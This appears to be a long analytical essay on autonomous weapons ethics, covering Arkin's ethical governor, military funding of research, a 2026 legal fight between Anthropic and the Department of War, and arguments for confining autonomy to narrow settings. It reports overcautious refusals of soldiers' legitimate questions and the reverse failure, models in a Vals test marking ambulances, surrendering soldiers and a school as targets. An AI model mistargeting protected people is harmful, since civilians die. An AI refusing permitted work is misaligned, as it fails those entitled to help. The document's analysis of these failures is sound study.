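- The US Naval Postgraduate School worked on underwater vehicles that check their plans against constraints while a mission is running, and tested them on searches in which some areas were off limits.
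- British researchers used formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, to check that an unmanned civilian aircraft would choose the most ethical plan available to it.
- A team in Bristol gave small humanoid robots a separate layer of software that predicts the consequences of each action before the robot takes it.
- Another group built a robot to help care for elderly people, which chooses between actions using principles based on ethicists' judgements about earlier cases.

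Most of these systems still use rules that people wrote, and only the first has much to do with war. Formal verification is better than a few demonstrations because it can cover every situation the program can represent. But a proof that an aircraft never fires when it classifies a nearby building as a hospital is no help if it misclassifies the hospital as a barracks. In 2017 Arkin described the whole field as in very early stages, and thought that battlefield use was likely "a decade or two away".

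Target recognition, which Arkin's team assumed, has changed most since 2009. Software trained on pictures can now recognise vehicles, buildings and people, so weapons can have the front end that the governor needs. That hasn't led armies to add the governor. The target types that investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drones' code amount to a list of obligations, and the published accounts mention no prohibitions. By Kokhanovskyy's description, the drones in the Ukrainian test had no prohibitions except the boundary of their search area.

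Neither case shows a weapon applying the laws of war reliably, and a few successful strikes wouldn't show it either. Even if all ten of Kokhanovskyy's drones had attacked only lawful targets, that result would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a weapon that attacks the wrong thing about a quarter of the time. To show with the same confidence that a weapon does so less than once in a thousand attacks, an army would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The trials would also have to resemble the war the army meant to fight with it, including an enemy trying hard to fool the weapon.

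## How military funding shapes the default values of armed machines

An autonomous weapon's default values are the prohibitions, permissions and thresholds it follows unless someone changes them. The US military has paid for much of the best-known research into how to choose these values. Matthias objected that an army has a conflict of interest when it operates a governor meant to restrain that army. The same conflict exists earlier, when researchers decide what the governor should forbid, because the organisation paying them wants to use the weapon.

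That doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. People who think armed robots could do some good are more likely to ask an army for money in the first place.

### What the military paid for

The Army Research Office, which funds basic research for the US Army, paid for Arkin's governor. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the office, Arkin (2009) says the project aimed to find out what soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public thought of letting robots kill, and to build into a robot's controller an ethical code consistent with the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the military's code of conduct. He doesn't say how much the office paid, but the project was small. In the period he reports on, it funded the equivalent of about two full-time people, made up of half the time of three graduate students, a bit over a third of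 an undergraduate's and a tenth of his own.

The Office of Naval Research sponsored *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) under two awards. The money paid for a study of the problems military robots raise rather than for building a robot. Lin, Bekey and Abney all worked at California Polytechnic State University. Cal Poly (2009) described the report, when releasing it to the public, as more than 100 pages on the state of robotics, ways of programming robots, just war, legal responsibility, and dangers ranging from accidental deaths to proliferation.

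In 2014 the same office gave $7.5 million over five years to a group of universities led by Tufts and including Brown and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The group wanted to find out what human moral competence consists of and how to give some of it to a robot. At Brown, the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues asked people about a runaway mining train that would kill four miners unless someone diverted it towards one. People expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice the one, and blamed it more if it didn't. At Tufts, Matthias Scheutz's laboratory built a small humanoid robot that refused an order to walk off the edge of a table until the person giving it promised to catch the robot.

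DARPA began its ASIMOV programme in 2024. The name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, and also refers to the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. DARPA wanted ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether a machine is ready to handle it. It said the programme wouldn't build weapons or the software that runs them. Late that year it hired seven organisations, including the University of New South Wales and the arms makers Lockheed Martin and RTX.

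### Which question and which standard

The research in all four projects is mostly about how an armed machine could behave acceptably, and much less about whether anyone should build one. A sponsor can therefore shape a field just by paying for research on some questions and not others, even if it never interferes with the answers.

Arkin's survey is a partial exception, because it included questions about whether robots should kill, and the answers were awkward for an army. In both open warfare and covert operations, 56% of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life, and 69% thought robots would make wars easier to start. Arkin published these results, and the Army Research Office didn't stop him. But he had promised both the survey and the governor software from the start, so his team built the software after the survey closed in October 2007. He wrote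 that the results would help the military "judiciously determine its most effective and appropriate usage" of such robots, which assumes that the military will use them.

This isn't a scandal, since an engineer can design seat belts without first settling whether people should drive. But if a government funded research on seat belts and never on railways, the country would end up with a lopsided view of transport even if every engineer were honest.

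Arkin's survey also bears on which standard counts as ethical. Two thirds of respondents (66%) wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The public and roboticists leaned that way, while more of the soldiers and policymakers favoured the same standards for both. The governor applies the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are the standards soldiers already have, so it is closer to what the soldiers and policymakers preferred. (It is stricter in one respect, since it requires an explicit obligation to attack as well as permission.)

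These percentages should be read with caution. Moshkina and Arkin write in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* that they ran the survey online and statistically analysed only the roboticists' answers. The typical respondent was a young Western man who liked robots, and only 11% were women. But the Army had agreed to the governor's standard before anyone answered the survey, so even results from a perfect sample wouldn't have affected it.

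The laws of war are a good standard in many ways, because states negotiated them partly to protect civilians and no single army can rewrite them. The rules of engagement, by contrast, are the army's own orders. Neither covers whether the war is justified, so a robot that spared civilians during an unprovoked invasion would count as behaving perfectly. Armies have traditionally judged their soldiers the same way, but a soldier can refuse to take part.

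Lin, Bekey and Abney likewise thought that acting at least as ethically as human soldiers was a sensible goal for robots, though they doubted that anyone could soon meet even that standard. The 2014 project is a better counterexample to the suspicion that the Navy simply pays for research that reflects its own values, because Malle asked ordinary people what they expected of a robot, and nobody could have worked out their answers from a naval manual.

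DARPA's ASIMOV program ties ethics most closely to its sponsor. DARPA told the contractors to base their measures on the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI. One contractor, CoVar, said it would represent situations together with the commander's intent and compute scores from them. If a machine scores well partly for doing what its commander wants, the score measures obedience as well as ethics. Obedience is reasonable to want in a weapon, but it conflicts with ethics when the commander is wrong.

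A standard set by the sponsor can also change when the sponsor's leaders change. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a memorandum with a section clarifying what "Responsible AI" means, subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". If a contractor had spent 2025 building a test of whether drones met the department's idea of responsibility, the department could change what counted as passing without needing philosophers to agree.

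### Who can switch the rules off, and who takes the blame

In Arkin's design, members of the military control every setting and can overrule the governor. Yet 59% of his survey respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Arkin had doubts about the override himself, so he wasn't just following the wishes of his military customer.

Scheutz's robot is easier to persuade. It stops refusing when someone promises to catch it, even though it can't check whether the promise is sincere. This is harmless in a robot on a table, but someone could get an armed robot with the same weakness to harm civilians by lying to it.

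The sponsor's influence is hard to see in any of this. Engineers usually let the user control a machine's settings, as when a washing machine's owner chooses the temperature. A weapon is unusual because the people who most need its restrictions are those it may be used against, and they have no access to the settings.

The evidence about blame is weaker still. Arkin's responsibility advisor records the operator who accepts a mission, not the officers who set its thresholds or the agency that bought the robot. This suits an institution that would rather blame its operators than itself. Respondents with military experience also assigned less blame for lethal errors than anyone else, no matter who was being blamed. But Arkin wrote that he wanted accountability built in "from the onset", and a written record of who accepted what is more than most weapons provide. Lin and colleagues, whom the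 Navy funded, treated legal responsibility as an open problem rather than resolving it in the Navy's favor.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, fought openly with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over who sets the limits on military use of Claude, Anthropic's language model. A language model could become part of a weapon if someone connected it to a drone and let it choose targets.

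The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use were looser than an ordinary customer's, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two.

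Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also said that giving up the limits would betray the values for which he and his colleagues had founded the company. Anthropic is well placed to judge what its own product can do, but as a software company it has no special authority on what is right.

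Hegseth's main reason was that no private company should have a veto over the military. He told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. His under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, added in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press.

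The evidence in the lawsuit didn't support the fear of sabotage. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department tests each new model before use, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

The worry about a veto is more serious. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. This resembles the second key in Arkin's override, except that a company would have held the key instead of the operator's superior. If missiles were minutes from a crowded barracks, nobody would want an officer to have to wait for a company to answer the phone. But an outsider is less likely than a superior to share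 the aims of the person asking.

The dispute was over a contract clause, not Claude's own defaults. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits and couldn't see how the department used the model. Dropping the clause would have left Claude unchanged but removed a promise, and with it Anthropic's standing to object if someone broke that promise. A clause like this also affects blame. In Sparrow's view, warnings like Amodei's emails pass responsibility from the programmers to the buyer, and an officer who let Claude choose targets after reading them could hardly claim ignorance.

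### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws against it. The main dates, which come from Lin's order and from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, are these:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
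| 26 February | Amodei refuses publicly |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces that he will label the company a supply chain risk |
| 3–4 March | The department makes the label formal and notifies Anthropic |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| 26 March | Lin blocks the label for the time being |
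| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the parallel label |
| 27 August | Lin rules the label before her illegal |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the parallel label |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks all the judges of that court to rehear the case |

Under the law Lin considered, a supply chain risk is the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. In March, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, she wrote that a department with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude". In August she found that the department had gone much further to punish Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment. It had banned military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unconnected with defence. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that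 would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, after the supply chain risk label had been signed, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The Washington court looked at a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", and that two of the three judges read it as requiring no hostile intent. They concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could restrict the department's operations even if the company never touched the model again. They also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought this law, like the other one,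 required malice.

Part of the majority's evidence looks thin. The law firm Steptoe lists two incidents the judges relied on. In the first, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin's order describes what seems to be the same incident at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one made for national security work. In the second, Anthropic had supposedly claimed that a possible operation would break its terms. Lin found that an unnamed executive had raised a question about an operation, that nobody recorded the question, and that Amodei told the department he had no objection.

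But even without those incidents, the majority is right on the broader point that a model that refuses unpredictably is bad to rely on in a war. If a medic asks how to treat a soldier exposed to nerve gas and the model declines to discuss chemical weapons, the soldier may die. The law requires human soldiers to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and Arkin wanted his robots to do the same, but neither duty includes refusing a request just because it sounds dangerous.

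The ruling may affect default values more than anything in the contract does, because it makes a model's trained reluctance a lawful ground for excluding its maker, even if the reluctance is reasonable. A company that wants military contracts now has a reason to train that reluctance away, and it doesn't have to disclose the change.

The case remained open in late November 2026. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that Anthropic argues the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government asked the full court on 18 November not to rehear the case, arguing that it raised no legal question of wide importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,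 expects a rehearing because the same court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department was also deploying advanced models tuned for military use. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview of 20 November in which Michael said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits in the court record. Yet American forces had used Claude in the war against Iran even after the talks collapsed, so the department evidently thought it reliable enough for that.

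### What other companies agreed to

Hegseth's January memorandum required every contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic's competitors have responded differently, and outsiders know only part of what they signed. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on records that his publication, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain.

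OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. The contract language it published allowed the department to use its systems for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This was a small concession, because the clause mostly bound the department to rules it had written for itself and could change. The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

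By July OpenAI was describing its terms more strictly. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement of 8 July that its defence contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and also exclude mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions. If the contracts ban these uses without qualification, the department accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had blacklisted Anthropic for demanding. That would support Lin's view that the department punished Anthropic for criticism. But OpenAI's summary could easily omit a qualification, and its earlier wording included an important one.

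Google's position has changed the most. In 2018, after employees protested against a project that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, it pledged not to design AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge and promised human oversight and respect for international law instead. Five months later it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, like Anthropic's. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had agreed to let its AI be used on classified systems for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the AI wasn't intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful operations and had to help adjust safety settings when the government asked. If the report is right, the contract gave a customer control over a machine's defaults.

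Elon Musk's xAI seems to have resisted least. Axios reported in February 2026 that the company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

A ban on unlawful killing is worth having, but no American law forbids autonomous weapons as such, so a promise to use a model only lawfully leaves open the use that Anthropic had tried to exclude. The department's lawyers would also normally be the first to decide whether a use was lawful, and their decision would often be final because few people outside the department would hear of it.

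### How often models refuse

Contracts restrict people, so they don't reveal what a model will do when someone asks it for help with a military task. Two tests published in 2026 give some idea.

EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for soldiers, had veterans of the US Army and special forces write questions that a soldier might reasonably ask. The company put these to 31 public models and three military ones. The most reluctant model refused 98.2% of the questions outright. EdgeRunner, which sells a product that answers such questions, treats these refusals as failures, and they may well be if a soldier needs the answer to stay alive.

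Vals AI, an American firm that evaluates models, showed AI models computer-generated battlefield scenes, as a drone might see them, and asked them to draw boxes around the military targets. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, most models did so. On a plain request, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of its responses, compared with 73% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, 71% for its Claude Opus 5.5 and only 36% for its Sonnet 5.5. The remaining responses were not necessarily all refusals, because a model can also try and find nothing.

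In a separate test with satellite pictures, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6% of responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%.

The company that the Pentagon blacklisted ended up with some of the most willing models, while the models of the company that accepted the Pentagon's terms became more reluctant, at least on this task. This is the opposite of what one would expect if military money simply made models more willing. Anthropic's model also did not behave as the company's written rules required. On 8 October, Anthropic had announced a ban on using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control. It called the Vals results "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards.

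The models' choice of targets was arguably worse than their willingness to mark them. Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. Vals also used real satellite photographs of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands next to a military compound. American missiles reportedly hit the school on 28 February 2026, and more than 150 people died, most of them schoolchildren. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of its responses, twice the highest rate among other companies' models. OpenAI's three models never marked it.

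This is awkward for Anthropic, which advertises its caution, but it supports what Amodei told the department about reliability. A model that usually mistakes a school for part of a base shouldn't choose targets. Refusals can prevent harm, but a soldier who had met only refusals would never have found out that the model makes this mistake.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models can now do some military and intelligence tasks that only a small number of highly trained experts could do before. An army that wanted this work done had to persuade some of those experts to take part, and they could refuse. If it uses a model instead, the model's default values may be the only remaining reason the work might be refused.

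### Telling influence from agreement

Militaries have their own reasons to want weapons that obey the law and behave predictably. A commander doesn't want a weapon that attacks friendly forces, as Patriot missile systems did in Iraq, and a massacre of civilians can lose him allies. So when researchers and officers agree that a weapon should follow the rules, military funding may not be the reason.

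The two sets of interests don't overlap completely, though. Arkin's guilt formula gives far more weight to a friendly soldier's death than to a civilian's. There's no reason to think an officer asked for this, but it shows how easily someone working for an army can adopt its priorities without being told to.

Private companies aren't obviously a better source of values. Nobody elected Amodei, and Google abandoned a pledge without asking the public. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" has some force, because a democracy's soldiers answer to its voters in a way that a company's board doesn't. But people in the targeted village don't vote in American elections. And a company that declines to sell a product isn't commanding an army, provided the military can find another supplier, as the department did.

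Showing that a sponsor influenced someone requires evidence that they would have acted differently without the sponsor's money or threats. The clearest case by that test is in Lin's order, though a different one made the news. Anthropic removed most of its restrictions after the department demanded that it remove them all. The threats that followed failed to influence the company, at least on the last two limits.

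Timing alone doesn't show that military funding changed a model's values. The Vals researchers connect Claude's new willingness to the constitution Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave. They say it dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The constitution governs how Claude deals with everyone, and Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's main demand while negotiating with it that month, so the change may not have been a concession to the Pentagon. Opus 5.5 may also just be better than its predecessor at finding things in pictures. Drafts and emails explaining why the wording changed could settle the matter. Similar records could show why Google dropped its weapons pledge. Its executives defended the decision by saying that democracies should lead in AI, and they may have believed it.

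The most useful evidence about the academic projects would be a list of the proposals their sponsors rejected, with the reasons. Suppose twenty laboratories apply for money, ten to make armed robots behave better and ten to investigate whether armies should have them. If the Army funds only the first ten, then ten years later there will be a large literature on ethical governors and a small one on doing without such robots, even if no researcher changed his mind, slanted a result or was told what to write. Arkin's published survey shows his honesty, but that honesty is not evidence against this kind of influence.

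## Whether autonomy should be confined to narrow settings

If nobody can be sure that a weapon's default values are good, one remedy is to use it only where those values will rarely matter. A gun that can't tell a fisherman from a marine does little harm in mid-ocean if its only targets are missiles. Many people who distrust autonomous weapons are content with Phalanx, the radar-guided gun on warships, presumably because it works in a narrow setting, where limits on place, time, type of target or task are tight enough that few morally hard situations arise.

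The argument for allowing autonomy in such settings, and nowhere else, goes roughly like this:

1. Machines make grave mistakes where choosing the right target depends on judging context.
2. Some settings hardly ever call for that kind of judgement.
3. So an army may use autonomous weapons in those settings, and only in those.

The premises don't show that armies may use autonomous weapons in narrow settings, or that they may use them only there. The first claim follows only if poor judgement is the one serious objection to these weapons, and people who think a machine should never kill anybody deny that. The second follows only if the machines would do worse elsewhere than the soldiers they replace, and Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, expects that one day they won't. The argument is also of little practical use if armies can't keep a weapon in the setting they built it for.

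### Where to draw the boundary

Arkin (2015) would limit autonomous weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. He uses the term "bounded morality" for keeping to moral standards in the situations a system was designed for, rather than in general. He would use the robots in intense wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians, and keep them out of counterinsurgencies. He also wants soldiers to stay on the battlefield beside them.

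His examples differ a lot in how much the robot has to work out. A man who has just fired a rifle from a window has identified himself as a target, so a robot that can locate the shot has much of the information it needs, though it may be unable to identify anyone else behind the window. Clearing a room is a narrow task, but the setting is not narrow, because behind the door there may be a gunman, a family hiding in the corner, or a gunman using the family as a shield. A robot can risk waiting longer than a soldier before it fires, but it still has to determine which of these it is facing.

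Canning, in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, would restrict autonomy by type of target rather than by setting. He was a chief engineer at a US Navy weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, and his rule was "Let the machines target other machines" and "Let men target men". His reasons were partly financial, because large numbers of armed robots would be too expensive if each needed its own operator. A robot following the rule would look for weapons, warn the people holding them, perhaps drive them off with a non-lethal device, and then destroy the weapons. If the army wanted to kill a person, an operator would take control through what Canning called a "Dial-a-Level" of autonomy.

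The law doesn't require this. Canning quotes a military lawyer who says soldiers may generally target an enemy fighter, his gun or both. Canning deliberately gives up some lawful targets. The advantage is that if the robot mistakes a shepherd's hunting rifle for an insurgent's, and the warning works, the shepherd loses only his rifle.

Canning's precedents are Phalanx, the Patriot, the automatic mode of the Aegis air-defence system, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, and CAPTOR, a mine that listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and launched a homing torpedo. He says each of them targets "the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer", and that people may still die as a secondary consequence. That description fits the mine poorly, because a submarine can have a hundred people inside who can't leave it the way an archer can put down a bow. They are lawful targets, so the mine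 isn't necessarily wrong, but an attack on the submarine is also an attack on them. In his slide on protecting the robots, Canning advises them to "Kill the source" of incoming fire, which is even harder to reconcile with his rule because the source of rifle fire usually includes a person.

The rule works best for weapons with nobody in or near them, such as missiles, drones and parked rocket launchers.

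Armies can also limit the area and duration of an attack, as the commander in the earlier case did when she confined her weapon to four kilometres of road for two hours. The Red Cross has proposed treaty limits of this sort. But a setting can be tightly limited and still be morally difficult. NPR's report on the Geneva talks, carried by WGCU, gives the example of a swarm programmed to kill everyone carrying a poster, which is a precisely defined type of target.

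### Guns on ships and guns on a border

In the open ocean, Phalanx comes close to satisfying the second premise of the argument. Few things except missiles fly low and very fast towards a warship, and a missile has no crew to surrender. A sailor has only seconds to decide, so requiring his approval would add little judgement and might mean losing the ship. Mistakes still happen. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at decoys that the battleship *Missouri* had launched, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

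But the setting is narrow because of the empty sea as much as the gun. The *Vincennes* was in the Persian Gulf, under a commercial air route, when its crew ordered the missile launch that brought down the Iranian airliner. Leaving the missiles on automatic might have been acceptable in the mid-Atlantic, but it would have been reckless there.

The usual example of a narrow setting on land is the Korean DMZ. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that can spot people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night, call out a warning and shoot them with a machine gun from up to 800 metres. Velez-Green argues that the gun makes war less likely. Waves of attackers might overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, so a gun that fires unless someone stops it makes an invasion look less promising.

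Velez-Green admits that current sensors can't distinguish combatants from civilians. Samsung's engineers dealt with this by programming the gun to treat every human in the DMZ as an enemy. Velez-Green thinks this is reasonable there because the zone is so heavily fortified that it contains no civilians, but he thinks the same gun would do more harm than good on the border between the United States and Mexico.

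An autonomous weapon in the Korean DMZ could still encounter people it should not attack. A South Korean farming village, Daeseong-dong, lies inside the zone. Most refugees from the North travel through China, as Velez-Green says, but not all do. In 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across at Panmunjom while his comrades shot him several times. The SGR-A1 sentry gun can reportedly recognise someone who drops his weapon and raises his hands, and Human Rights Watch (2012) published a photograph of a test with a "surrendering" soldier. But a soldier fleeing for his life in an enemy uniform may not do either of these things.

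Velez-Green says that an operator could switch off a gun that had started shooting the wrong people, but probably not in time to save the first of them. One such death may be enough to cause a crisis on that border, which weakens the claim that the gun keeps the peace.

It isn't certain that Samsung's gun can fire by itself. The head of the Samsung team said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision, and Velez-Green infers from this that the robot could make that decision. He cites several other sources that agree, including Lin, Bekey and Abney's report for the Navy. Samsung denies that the gun can fire by itself, and Human Rights Watch writes in a caption that it fires if a human grants the command.

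More is known about a rival gun, the Super aEgis II, which can detect and fire at people up to three kilometres away by itself, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?*. An engineer at DoDAAM, its maker, says in *killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016) that the original version fired automatically, but that "all of our customers asked for safeguards" because they feared the gun might make a mistake. StrategyPage (2020) reports that a distant operator normally controls several of the guns at once.

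The best-known narrow setting for a machine that shoots people seems to be one where its owners usually keep a person in charge, despite having strong military reasons to let it fire on its own. Keeping a person in charge has drawbacks too. StrategyPage also mentions a border incident in which South Korean troops tried to use a remotely controlled machine gun and it failed because of a "system problem".

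### The same sensor in two places

The setting matters largely because it affects what share of the people a weapon's sensor flags are civilians. Suppose an army uses a sensor that flags 95% of combatants and 5% of civilians in two places with 2,000 people each. In a market town where 1 person in 20 is a combatant, the sensor would flag 95 combatants and 95 civilians. In a line of trenches where 19 in 20 are combatants, it would flag 1,805 combatants and 5 civilians.

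| | Town | Trenches |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants present | 100 | 1,900 |
| Civilians present | 1,900 | 100 |
| Combatants flagged | 95 | 1,805 |
| Civilians flagged | 95 | 5 |
| Civilians as a share of those flagged | 50% | about 0.3% |

A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a combatant by 19, which is 95% divided by 5%. In the town the odds start at 1 to 19, so a flag makes them even. In the trenches they start at 19 to 1 and rise to 361 to 1. For only 1 in 100 flagged people to be a civilian, about 84% of the people in the area would have to be combatants. The Patriot crews in Iraq faced the same problem as the army in the town, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

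A better sensor could make up for a worse setting. To do as well in the town as the original does in the trenches, it would have to flag civilians about 360 times less often, or about 1 in 7,200, while still flagging 95% of combatants. The example therefore doesn't show that autonomy in towns is wrong in principle.

Confining the weapon to a narrow setting doesn't make any particular civilian safer either. A woman who brings bread to the trenches has the same 5% chance of being flagged as she would in the town, and the weapon's record looks better in the trenches only because fewer civilians are there. If a human sentry would have mistaken her for a soldier 1 time in 100, the weapon is five times as dangerous to her as the sentry. Simpson and Müller require autonomous weapons to expose enemy civilians to less risk than soldiers do, so this weapon would fail their test in the trenches, even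 though its record looks best there.

### Surrender, wounds and deception

The calculation treats every flagged combatant as a lawful target. If a tenth of the 1,805 combatants flagged in the trenches are wounded or trying to surrender, the weapon will attack about 180 people who are not lawful targets, 36 times the number of civilians it attacks. One would expect to find such people in trenches after an assault. Arkin lists recognising them among the profound technological challenges that remain.

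The calculation also assumes that the error rates stay constant. Enemy soldiers who have studied the sensor will try to look like civilians and may try to make it fire at the wrong people. Canning worried that an enemy could trick armed robots into killing people they shouldn't, and that political support for the robots would then disappear almost at once. He suggested recording everything the robots' sensors detected, as American police cars film traffic stops, to provide evidence of the enemy's guilt. He doesn't mention that the recordings would be equally good evidence of the army's own guilt.

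Operating a weapon for longer also gives it more chances to make a mistake. If the sensor scans everyone once an hour, and each scan carries a separate 5% risk of wrongly flagging a civilian, a civilian who stays for 14 hours is more likely than not to be flagged at least once. Real mistakes are less independent than that, since a shepherd whose crook looks like a rifle will look armed in every scan. But the added risk is still a good reason to limit how long the weapon operates, even if nothing else in the area changes.

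A missile can't surrender or be wounded, though Phalanx can still be deceived when defending against missiles, as happened by accident with the *Missouri*'s decoys. A tank's crew can be wounded, or can climb out with their hands up. So a rule that machines may attack only machines completely avoids the problem of surrender only if the targets have no people inside.

### Would confinement cost lives?

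Arkin's reason for wanting robots in war at all is that soldiers behave so badly. In 2006 the US Army Surgeon General's office surveyed soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq, and Arkin quotes the results at length:

- About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property when it wasn't necessary.
- Fewer than half (47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines) thought that troops owed noncombatants dignity and respect.
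- 17% thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.
- 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines didn't agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

In a survey of troops, angry ones were about twice as likely as calm ones to mistreat people, and losing a team member was associated with more violations. A robot doesn't get angry or seek revenge. Arkin adds that it needn't protect itself, that it may one day have better sensors and combine information faster, and that it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it. It might also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of bending new information to fit expectations, which he thinks contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster. If he is right, confining such robots to ships and borders would leave civilians everywhere else exposed to the kinds of abuse the survey found.

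Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, takes a similar view in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He writes that most proposed restrictions are well intentioned but often ill informed, and likely to put "additional lives at risk".

The survey is good evidence that anger and grief make troops treat civilians worse. It's much weaker evidence about unlawful killing, since the 10% admitted to hitting people or damaging property. A robot could prevent those acts only by taking over the patrols and house searches in which they happen. In the same paper, Arkin cites a study that points the other way. It found that of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, only 15% had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned how the study's author got his figures. But if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, that reluctance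 has saved some lives, and a robot without anger would lack it too.

A deeper difficulty is that the survey comes from Iraq, where most of the fighting in 2006 was counterinsurgency, the kind of war from which Arkin would exclude the robots. Bounded morality applies where few civilians are present, so its conditions usually don't hold in the places where soldiers mistreat civilians most. Confinement therefore leads to few additional deaths for now, because no existing machine could do the work that would prevent them. It would lead to more if robots got much better and the rules stayed the same.

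Arkin largely accepts this. He supports a moratorium until researchers find out whether the technology can protect civilians, followed by a "careful, graded introduction", and he says he isn't averse to a ban if it can't. He doesn't explain how a weapon would qualify to move from one setting to the next. Guarding a ship for ten years without error wouldn't show how a robot would behave in a town, because it would have had no civilians to spare at sea. Tests in mock villages would help, but the volunteers know the schedule and don't panic. At some point an army would have to try the weapon among real civilians, most likely those of another country.

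### An empty desert

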